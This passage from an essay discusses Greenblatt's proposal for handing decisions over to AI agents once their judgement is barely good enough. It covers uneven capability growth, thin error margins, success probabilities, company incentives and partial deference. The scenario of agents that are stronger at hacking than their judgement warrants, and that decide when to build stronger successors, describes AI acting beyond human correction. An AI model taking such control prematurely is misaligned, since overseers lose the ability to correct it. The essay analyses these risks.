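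Another objection is that nobody can locate the minimum, because an agent's abilities improve at different rates. OpenAI's mathematics model can apparently solve problems that specialists could not, yet some of its papers are so badly written that specialists can't use them. An agent that has only just become good enough at strategy could be far better than any person at mathematics, programming or hacking. Greenblatt raises this possibility himself. As a partial remedy, he suggests that developers deliberately improve abilities that companies might neglect, such as careful reasoning about confusing questions, so that agents reach the minimum before they become dangerous in other ways.

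Setting the bar low also leaves little room for error. If developers slightly overestimate an agent's judgement, an agent they consider barely good enough will fall short, and it would then be deciding when to build something stronger. Greenblatt counts on the agents to improve themselves, and on people to make up for the agents' weaknesses until later ones can take over.

Greenblatt puts the chance of success above 90% if the handover starts well and the agents have a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, perhaps a month. Most of the uncertainty is about whether that condition will be met. If the chance of starting well were 60%, an illustrative figure, the overall chance would be about 54%. The plan also requires a company to stop making its models more capable at about the point where they become most valuable. Greenblatt expects companies to be biased towards carrying on, possibly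 using safety as an excuse, and to put off the handover because it sounds frightening.

The more practical part of his proposal is partial deference, in which people hand over one kind of decision at a time and keep control of the rest. Mathematicians already do something close to this when they accept a long Lean proof. They trust the machine on the argument but decide for themselves whether the theorem is the one they wanted.
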